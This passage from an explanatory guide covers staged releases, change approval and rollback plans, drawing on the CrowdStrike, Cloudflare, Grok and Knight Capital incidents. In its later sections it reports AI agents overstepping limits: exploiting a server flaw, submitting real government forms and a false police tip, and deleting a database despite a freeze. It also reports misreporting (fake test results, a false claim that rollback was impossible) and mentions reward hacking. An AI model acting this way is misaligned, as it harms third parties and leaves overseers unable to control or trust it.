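CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a February 2024 sensor version that introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. No test revealed the mismatch, because every test rule accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never had to read it. CrowdStrike stress-tested the rule type on 5 March and released four rules of that type by late April without trouble.

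At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more updates, one of which needed a particular value in field 21. The automatic validator passed it because the validator was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Sensors tried to read the missing 21st value and crashed Windows, on millions of devices according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of sensors were back online.

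CrowdStrike had in effect treated each new rule as a standard change, testing the type once and then trusting later rules of that type. Its review cites the March test, trust in the validator and the earlier successes as the reasons for releasing the July rules. But the four earlier rules had all left the last field open, so their success was no evidence that a rule using that field would work.

A canary stage would probably have caught the fault within minutes, because crashed computers are easy to notice. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule and releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each release to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates.

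Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, had a similar gap. One of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a "feature file" that lists about 60 traits. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes with a database query and sent it to its whole network so the model could keep up with new bots.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database (Cloudflare, 2025). A database query then began to return duplicates, and the file built from its results grew past 200 features, the limit for the software that reads it. That software also handles customers' traffic, and it failed.

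The engineers were making the database change gradually, which is normally good practice, but here it made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering, and staff suspected an attack. They fixed the problem by replacing the file with an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, three hours after the first errors, and everything was working by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

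Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but the model gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. Monitoring that only checked for crashes would have missed this failure.

Cloudflare already released software in stages. New versions went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and the release system could reverse them automatically. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that configuration changes had no such stages and could reach 90% of servers within seconds. The company concluded that this speed was useful but "rarely necessary". By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a tool that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses bad ones. If a server can't read a new feature file, it now keeps using the old one.

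Cloudflare also has AI reviewers check all its code against engineering rules, some of which it wrote after the outages. It believes these rules would have stopped the November fault and another in December. That is plausible, but engineers have already studied both faults, so it is weak evidence that the rules would stop a new one.

The general remedy is to use one release path for everything that can alter a system's behaviour, including code, data, prompts and thresholds. At the insurer, the claims team might use an administration page to add a list of approved repair firms to the assistant's documents, and customers would get answers based on it seconds later. If the list contained last year's telephone numbers, no reviewer would have had a chance to catch the error. Sending the file through the same path as a new model would record the change, test it automatically and start it at the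 first rollout stage.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that building that path takes a lot of work and that nobody sees the benefit when it goes well. The newsletter argues that small companies shouldn't stage every configuration change, because staging slows down their products. An insurer with one assistant could do something simpler, such as having the assistant use each new document with 1% of customers for an hour. That is about 40 conversations, which is enough to notice a file that breaks the assistant but not one that makes its answers slightly wrong.

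### Someone edits the live prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had "circumvented" xAI's review process for prompt changes.

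xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. The last promise suggests that at least one employee could do so before. xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether somebody used a permission that nobody should have had, or misused one that xAI kept for emergencies.

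The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. People who skip a review may mean no harm. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves a deleted post in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI describes an employee who changed the prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help. An engineer at the insurer who sees wrong answers on a Saturday and rewrites a sentence of the prompt would be doing much the same.

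Publishing the prompts was a weak safeguard. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update to other code had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the problem did not appear in its published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, so the published prompt could differ from the one Grok was following.

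Restricting access technically works better here than relying on a rule. The insurer can let only its release software write to the live prompt, and configure that software to install only versions with a recorded approval from someone other than the author. The restriction must also cover AI agents, since an agent with an engineer's permissions, like the tools at Amazon, could make the same edit.

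The insurer should also check that the lock is working. Every few minutes, a separate program can calculate a fingerprint (a short code that changes if any character changes) of the instructions the model is receiving and compare it with the one in the change record. The program has to read the full text that reaches the model, because a check on the stored prompt could miss old instructions that other code adds later, as in Grok's July failure. It also has to ignore parts that are supposed to vary, such as the date and the customer's name, or it will raise an alarm in every conversation.

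With the lock in place, the engineer who notices a problem on Saturday has to find a colleague before fixing it. The insurer needs a second person on call, and customers get bad answers while that person reads the change. Whoever administers the release software can still bypass the lock. The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping the logs where the administrator can't alter them.

### A partner releases first

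OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a paper for the British government, Microsoft (2023) wrote that they had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. The companies' teams documented the risks they had found, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added, and the board reviewed these documents. Microsoft then carried out its own review of the finished product.

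In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. The story took more than three years to come out. After Bing's chatbot alarmed users in February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

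The New Yorker published a fuller account in April 2026, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises. Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which CEO Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India.

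That confirmation covers the model and doesn't quite amount to an admission that the approval was missing. But Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, supported the second point when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the release came before the safety board's evaluation, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). She didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because OpenAI would need people to follow its safety processes reliably as models became more powerful.

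OpenAI's directors also had trouble knowing which sign-offs existed. McCauley testified that Altman once told them the safety board had reviewed three ChatGPT variants, when it had reviewed only one (Courthouse News). CryptoRank lists the India release among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

An agreement between partners should count any use by people outside the two companies as a release, however few they are. A team may not think of a trial in one country as a release, but what Microsoft called its trial in India made no difference to the people using Bing there.

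The partners could also enforce this technically. Microsoft could run the model for its own staff, and the release software could check for the joint board's approval before anyone else can use it. OpenAI could instead encrypt the model's weights and withhold the key until the joint board approves, but that would be less practical. Microsoft's engineers need the model early to build a product around it, and OpenAI was developing its models in Microsoft's data centres anyway. With the release check, OpenAI would have to trust Microsoft's software or pay somebody to inspect it, and a delay at either company would hold up both. Sending the directors the board's list of approvals would take almost no effort, and they would no longer depend on the CEO's summary.

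### The supplier changes the model

The usual protection against an overnight model update, like the one at the appliance shop, is version pinning, which means requesting a fixed version that the supplier has promised not to change. The shop's software would request, for example, "assistant-2026-01-15" instead of "assistant-latest". Switching to a newer version would again be the shop's own change, which its board could review.

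Pinning works for software that connects to a model through the supplier's programming interface (API). Staff who use a supplier's chat app usually have no equivalent, and the supplier can change that app's prompt at any time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared what eight AI companies disclosed about their system prompts. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps and had committed to logging changes to them, and xAI published Grok's. The other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published none for their most advanced systems.

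Even an API customer may not control all the instructions its model receives. The prompts xAI published include text that the company adds before its API customers' own prompts. If xAI edits that text, a customer's assistant could behave differently even though the version numbers of its model and prompt haven't changed. Fixing the version also doesn't protect against faults in the supplier's servers, such as Anthropic's routing fault in 2025.

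Customers therefore need to test the service regularly as well as pin the version. If the insurer's supplier had silently switched the insurer from model 4 to model 5, the evaluators' 600 flood questions would have revealed the change, because model 4 got 9 wrong and model 5 got 33. If the insurer asks the same questions every night and investigates whenever 19 or more answers are wrong, it should get about one false alarm a year and have more than a 99% chance of noticing the switch on the first night. The test would add only 0.6% to the conversations the insurer pays for, but it needs software that marks the answers accurately. It also covers only floods, so it would miss a change that affected only answers about stolen bicycles.

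Pinned versions expire, as the insurer's model 4 will on 30 June. After that date the assistant may stop working or start using a model that the insurer hasn't tested. Pinning gives advance notice of when the model will change, but this helps only if somebody has recorded the date and started the next review in time.

The main drawback is that replacing each expiring model takes a full round of sign-offs. A company with ten assistants, each on a version that lasts a year, would have to replace a model almost every month. It would also have to wait for improvements.

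### Emergency routes and "minor" changes

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the first. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They raised a memory limit so they could inspect more of each incoming request, and they released this change gradually. An internal testing tool didn't support the higher limit. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the system that updates every server within seconds.

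Switching off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors until engineers reversed the change 25 minutes later.

Cloudflare rolled out the urgent change in stages but applied the incidental one everywhere at once. The engineers had followed a written procedure for switching off rules, but nobody had used it on that kind of rule before. Cloudflare had known since November that instant changes were dangerous and was still building the replacement.

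Removing something can cause problems, though people tend to assume it is safe. If the appliance shop switches off its assistant's refund tool in an emergency but the prompt still tells the assistant to settle complaints itself, the assistant may go on promising refunds it can no longer pay.

Staff may also choose a fast route on purpose. If normal approval takes a week and emergency approval takes an hour, an engineer with a deadline has a reason to classify a routine change as an emergency. The Financial Conduct Authority's figure on emergency changes doesn't show how many were urgent, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

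An organisation can use its own records to check why staff use the emergency route. For each emergency change, the insurer's change manager could ask what harm customers would have suffered if the change had waited for the next ordinary decision. If 18 of the 30 emergency changes in a quarter could have waited, staff are using the route mainly to save time. Tightening it might only push them to describe their changes as minor, so the insurer should first try to make normal approval faster.

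Minor changes are too numerous to check individually, but the change manager can read a random sample. If 5% of them are more serious than their authors claimed, a sample of 20 a month has a 64% chance of including at least one in the first month and an 87% chance within two. Teams can also set the release software to override the author's description, for example so that no prompt edit counts as minor. The drawback is that even a spelling correction then has to wait for a review.

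Locks and checks like these can also slow the response to a real emergency. In both of Cloudflare's outages, its own access controls kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems were down because they depended on the network that had failed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that was also down.

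Many companies therefore have a "break glass" procedure, which gives certain people extra access in an emergency. Cloudflare's had covered only a handful of people and a limited set of tools. The company has since created backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill in April 2026. These procedures also create another way around the approvals. To limit misuse, companies could make the extra access expire after an hour or two and alert a second person as soon as anyone uses it. The change manager could then review how it was used the next day.

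Even an urgent change can often go through a very short rollout stage. Automated checks detected the November outage three minutes after the first errors and the December outage three minutes after the change, so trying each change on a few servers for five minutes would probably have prevented most of the damage. The December change could have waited that long because the tool it switched off was harming nobody.

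Five minutes at 1% of traffic is too short for a prompt change, because the insurer would see only about three conversations. For an urgent prompt change, someone should instead run a few dozen prepared questions and read the answers before release, which might take 15 minutes. But if the assistant is showing customers other people's policies, staff should take it offline for everyone immediately, because each further conversation could expose another customer's policy.

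## Rollback plans: what can be undone and how fast

The insurer's rehearsal took 11 minutes and showed that staff can switch back to model 4. But the operations lead changed back only the model's name and left the new prompt in place, so the rehearsal didn't show whether customers would get good answers afterwards.

Prompt 61, which the team wrote for model 4, includes three reminders not to promise that the insurer will pay a claim, because model 4 tended to stop following that instruction in long conversations. Model 5 follows instructions more literally, so the team cut two of the reminders from prompt 62. If the team rolls back to model 4 but keeps prompt 62, the assistant may start promising payments again. The evaluators haven't tested that combination, only model 4 with prompt 61 and model 5 with prompt 62.

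Each part that staff can roll back separately doubles the number of possible combinations, so a release that changes six parts has 64. Evaluators will normally have tested only two of these, the complete old version and the complete new one. Staff should roll back all the changed parts together, or test any other combination they intend to use.

### What the plan should contain

The model swap did not change the insurer's tools or documents, but other releases do, and some parts are harder to restore than a prompt.

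The assistant uses a search index to find the right passage in its documents. An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answers, turns each passage into a list of numbers, which the index stores. The software does the same with the customer's question and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. Numbers from different embedding models aren't comparable, so if a team restores the old embedding model but keeps the new index, the assistant will retrieve passages more or less at random.

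Thresholds are also specific to each model. Suppose the assistant hands a conversation to staff when its confidence score falls below 0.7. If the old model generally gives lower scores than the new one, restoring it without its own threshold could send thousands of extra customers to the phone line.

Stored data causes the most trouble, because the new version keeps adding to it. A new version might record the cause of a claim as "F2" where the old one wrote "flood". After a week, the old version can't read hundreds of claims. Engineers avoid this by splitting the change into three releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second starts writing the new format, and the third, some weeks later, drops support for the old one. The team can always go back one release and still read all its data.

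Some things must not be rolled back. If the insurer rolled back on 20 April by restoring a complete snapshot from 15 March, it would also bring back five-week-old policy documents and lose every claim customers had opened since then. The plan should list these exceptions too.

| Part of the plan | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Version to return to | Model 4 with prompt 61 |
| What goes back with it | Tool settings, answer filters and the threshold for handing over to staff, as of 15 March |
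| What stays | Current policy documents, claims and customer records |
| Trigger | The rollout's stop rules, or any other serious fault |
| Who may order it | Release software for leaked policies and failed conversations; Marta Duarte for harmful advice; the operations lead on call for anything urgent |
| Time it takes | 11 minutes, or about 750 more conversations with model 5 |
| If it fails | Take the assistant offline and show customers the claims phone number |
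| Last rehearsed | 12 March, with prompt 61 and 600 test questions |
| Expires | 30 June, when the supplier withdraws model 4 |

Who may order the rollback affects customers more than the 11 minutes do. If the order had to wait for the board's next Thursday meeting, up to 700,000 more conversations could go to a faulty model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide for developers whose models prove dangerous after release, describes how Toyota let any worker on the production line pause production by pulling a cord, called an Andon cord. Amazon's customer support staff can similarly pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

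The insurer could let anyone in the claims team stop the new model but let only Duarte restart it. A mistaken rollback that lasted a day would cause about 500 extra wrong answers about cover, which seems acceptable a few times a year but not every week.

### Switching back, switching off and repairing forward

The fastest way to roll back is to keep the old version running beside the new one and redirect customers' requests to it. The insurer can do this because its complete old assistant still answers flood questions. However, the old assistant handles about 5,000 conversations a day and would immediately have to handle 100,000. Suppliers often cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, so the insurer should arrange a higher limit beforehand and test it in a rehearsal. Keeping the old assistant available costs little if the insurer pays by use, but a company that runs models on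 its own chips may have to keep a second set idle.

Switching traffic back to the previous version suits a fault that is serious or not yet understood, because staff can investigate after switching. It doesn't help when both versions share the faulty part, such as a corrupted set of policy documents.

Turning off one feature works better when the fault is confined to that feature. If the new assistant opens claims on the wrong policies, the insurer can disconnect the claim-opening tool and keep the assistant answering questions. The team has to build this switch before the release. It also needs a prompt ready that leaves out the tool, or the assistant will keep offering to open claims, as the appliance shop's assistant did with refunds.

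Repairing forward means leaving the new version in place and releasing a fix for it. This is the best choice when the old version is worse than the faulty one, for example because it has a security hole that the new version closed. It is the only choice when the old version no longer exists, as after 30 June. But repairs tend to be slow. Suppose each attempt takes two hours to write, test and release, and has a 70% chance of working. The repair will take 2/0.7, or about 2.9 hours, on average. In that time the assistant would have about 12,000 conversations, compared with 750 during the rollback.

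Teams can combine a prompt edit with a rollback. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt to reduce harm, then started a rollback that took about 24 hours.

### How undoing a release added to Knight Capital's losses

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release, and its attempt to undo the release made the problem worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

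Knight had written new code for its order router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day. The router splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

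In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares it had already traded for a customer, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending orders to the market after it had filled the customer's order.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. The staged rollout was unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the programme that used the flag hadn't started. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

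When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those seven servers began to run Power Peg as well.

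In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The eventual loss was roughly $10 million per minute. The SEC did not say how much of the loss came from removing the new code.

Knight's rollback failed because staff restored the old code but kept sending it orders that used the flag's new meaning. Removing the latest release is a reasonable first guess when trouble begins the morning it comes into use, but this combination, like model 4 with prompt 62, had not been tested. Knight would also have had to refuse orders with the flag, or else disconnect the router entirely. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

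Knight also shows why staff should check a rollback as carefully as a release. After a rollback, the insurer's fingerprint check, which compares the live prompt with the approved one, could confirm that every server is running the version named in the plan.

### Weights, answers and actions

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't roll back the release, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their guide for this reason. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it could have stopped before the largest version, but it couldn't have recalled the smaller ones. Approvers should therefore treat publishing weights as a permanent decision. Sharing weights with a partner is easier to undo, but the developer would need the partner's cooperation to withdraw the model.

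Before release, developers can undo some of a model's training by returning to an earlier saved copy of its weights. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after finding signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly.

Rolling back a model that customers already use affects only future answers. Customers still have the answers that model 5 gave them, and the insurer has to find those customers. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, propose a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasts that links each published forecast to its data, its model version and any changes people made to it. With similar records, the insurer could list every customer who got an answer from the faulty version and write to those who had asked about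 cover.

Agents that act on other systems leave more to repair. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. At the insurer, changing a customer's preferred language is reversible. Opening a claim by mistake is compensatable, since staff can close it and apologise, although the record and the customer's confusion remain. Sending a customer's medical details to a stranger is irreversible. The rollback plan should put every action the assistant can take into one of these groups, and a person should approve the irreversible ones beforehand.

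### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a server script and used it to run commands on the server. Another submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

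In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form about an unsolved homicide on a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

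Rolling back to an earlier model could not have withdrawn that tip. Anthropic had to tell the police, and did so on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. That was 72 days after the event, and the company took nine more days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The police site had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. With a weaker filter, detectives might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

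Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new safeguards blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This is a useful check but weak evidence of how they will handle new cases, because the company already knew what to look for. Companies may also have less choice about disclosure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said they now require AI companies to notify affected parties.

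An organisation whose agents use outside systems should focus on shortening the 72 days. It needs a log of everything its agents submit, send or change outside the organisation, and someone to read a sample every few days. The rollback plan should also name the person who contacts those affected, because staff may otherwise spend the first week working out whose job that is.

### The database at Replit

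In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) reports that the agent also created 4,000 fictional users and false test results. The paper blames both the agent and its setup, because the agent had more permissions than it needed and nothing separated its experiments from the live data.

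The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click way to restore a whole project. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to The Stack.

Lemkin had asked the agent a question it had no reliable way to answer. A language model will produce a fluent reply about backups whether or not it has information about them. If Lemkin had accepted the reply, he might have started rebuilding months of work by hand. With a written plan, he would have known where the backups were and how to restore them without consulting the system that had just caused the damage.

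Even a working backup can restore data only to its state when the copy was made. If the insurer copies its claims database at 2:00 every night and an agent deletes the database at 16:00, restoring the copy loses 14 hours of claims. The insurer can recover those claims only if it keeps a separate log of each change.

Gradual damage to data is harder to repair than a deletion. Suppose an agent puts the wrong address on one customer record in 200 over six weeks before anyone notices. Every backup made since the errors began contains some of them, and earlier backups lack six weeks of genuine updates. Staff would have to reverse the agent's changes one at a time, which requires a log that distinguishes them from changes by customers and staff.

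### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

A rollback can also fail because people have come to rely on a particular version. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmer manner and described the loss as they would the loss of a friend. Within a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

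OpenAI could restore access to GPT-4o quickly because it was still running the model for developers. Reversing the decision would have been much harder if OpenAI had already given the model's computing capacity to GPT-5.

The protests don't prove that GPT-4o was better for its users. In April OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the same model too flattering, and people may become attached to a model because of the qualities a safety team wants to remove. But OpenAI could have learned how strongly people felt by keeping both models available for a few weeks and seeing who switched back.

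Users' dependence on a model also makes it harder to withdraw if it proves harmful. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. ChatGPT users had been using GPT-4o for more than a year. A company that finds a serious fault in a model that old has to expect that withdrawing it will anger customers, break products and lose some business to competitors, so it will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

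### Between full service and shutdown

Developers are more likely to act early if they have options less drastic than shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues describe five groups of measures that a developer can combine. Ordinary organisations can also use versions of them.

| Measure | What a developer might do | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block abusive accounts, or serve only approved customers | Offer the assistant only to customers who have logged in |
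| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Cap the number of claims the assistant can open per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop the model from acting on its own | Have staff approve every claim before it opens |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web access and other tools | Send flood questions to staff |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model | Take the assistant offline |

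The right measure depends on how the harm grows. Rate limits work well against spam, because cutting messages by 90% removes about 90% of the harm, but they do little against someone who needs only one recipe for a poison. Blocking accounts works until the same people open new ones.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with two invented incidents. In the first, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical, and people use them for a political destabilisation campaign and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers find ways past a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers letting approved customers keep their access, but attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

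Companies have since used several of these measures. Anthropic limited tools by cutting internet access in evaluations, though not in customers' products. OpenAI restricted both users and capabilities when it limited GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions at launch. It is hard to tell how much harm these measures prevented, because the companies haven't published figures to compare.

Partial measures also affect customers who did nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to put the right to impose them into contracts, and to agree on substitutes with customers whose services are critical to safety. A substitute could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The insurer should check whether its contract lets the supplier cut its request allowance without notice. If it does, "take the assistant offline and show the phone number" needs to work even on a day when the insurer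 has released nothing.

### Software for undoing an agent's actions

Agent researchers have begun to treat recovery as a separate ability from doing the task. Sah and colleagues tested recovery with a common network fault. An agent tells a payment service to charge a customer, the service does so, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice.

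Each task ran twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, to separate agents that recovered badly from agents that couldn't do the task at all. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the normal runs. With a simple rule to retry after an error, they recovered in only 21% of the cases where they had completed the normal run. They duplicated an action in 58% of all runs with a lost confirmation.

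The best remedy was to have the servers ignore repeated requests. An agent can attach a label, called an idempotency key, to each request, and the server ignores any request whose label matches one it has already carried out. Recovery rose to 33% when only some of the services supported this, and to 97%, with no duplicates, when all of them did. An organisation about to let an agent make payments should therefore check whether the payment service recognises repeated requests before spending money on a more capable agent.

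Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. On four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues compared the simple retry with a method that first checks what has already happened:

| When the fault occurs | Recovery with a simple retry | Recovery when the agent checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change starts | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

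A change that stops halfway is the hardest case, and a failed rollback canLeave a system in that state too. Checking first helped with only one of the four tasks, in which the agent could see that a new service was already in place and continue from there. In another, a leftover lock file blocked all further work and the agent had no way to remove it. Agents therefore need to see a half-finished change and have permitted ways to repair it. These results come from simulated services and a small number of tasks with one fault each, so the percentages may not carry over to real systems, but the difference between the stages is large.

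Other projects try to reverse an agent's work after it goes wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which repairs online services and records each action in order. If a repair makes the service worse, an "undo agent" reverses the actions, starting with the latest. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts and shows them to the person who must approve the action. This could improve sign-off considerably, because the approver would see something like "to undo: restore 4,112 records from last night's backup, losing today's changes" as well as the proposed command.

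*AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's working memory and its computer environment to an earlier point, but keeps notes from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) takes a similar approach. In one of its examples, an agent kept trying to open a file with tools that its computer lacked. A separate reviewing program detected the lack of progress and sent the agent back to an earlier point, and the agent then found a simpler method. According to the paper, the agent might have succeeded without going back, since the main benefit was to clear four dead ends from its memory. These systems can restore files and programs inside the agent's own environment, but they couldn't have retrieved the tip from the Philadelphia police.

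### Does a rollback plan make approvers less careful?

Approvers who trust a rollback plan may take more risks, an effect Sagan calls overcompensation. A board member who hears that the insurer can return to model 4 in 11 minutes may ask fewer questions about flood answers. Teams may also come to treat customers as testers because they believe they can always undo a bad release. An unrehearsed plan is worse, because it encourages the same confidence without providing the protection.

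However, someone who writes a rollback plan has to think about how the change could fail, and at the insurer this led a board member to discover that the plan would expire on 30 June. Some relaxation is also reasonable, because if staff can easily undo a change, the organisation loses less by approving it quickly, and customers get the benefits of good changes sooner. Overcompensation also didn't make Ghaffarzadegan's simulated security system backfire.

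Direct evidence about people who approve AI releases is lacking, but simple arithmetic shows how careless they would have to become before the plan did more harm than good. Let s be the share of a bad release's harm that is irreversible, and r the share of the remaining harm that a rollback prevents. With a plan, each bad release does this fraction of the harm it would otherwise have done:

s + (1 − s)(1 − r)

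If a rollback plan prevents 90% of the harm from each bad release, approvers could let through up to ten times as many bad releases as they would without a plan before total harm was higher.

| Irreversible share of the harm (s) | Harm per bad release, compared with no plan | Bad releases that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 1.1 |

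A rollback plan may make approvers less careful. If a prompt edit makes replies too long, rolling it back stops nearly all the harm, and approvers are unlikely to become the ten times as careless it would take to cancel that benefit. If an agent sends money or submits forms to the police, rollback can't undo most of the harm, so a 10% rise in bad approvals could be enough to cancel the benefit. Boards should therefore relax their review only for changes whose effects are mostly reversible, and should judge the others as if no rollback existed.

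The insurer's board can also ask for the evidence file to include an estimate of the harm expected before a rollback begins. If the new model doubles the rate of harmful advice, the insurer expects about 24 extra cases by the time its test detects the problem. Returning to model 4 in 11 minutes won't help those customers, so Duarte has to accept that risk before the first stage starts.
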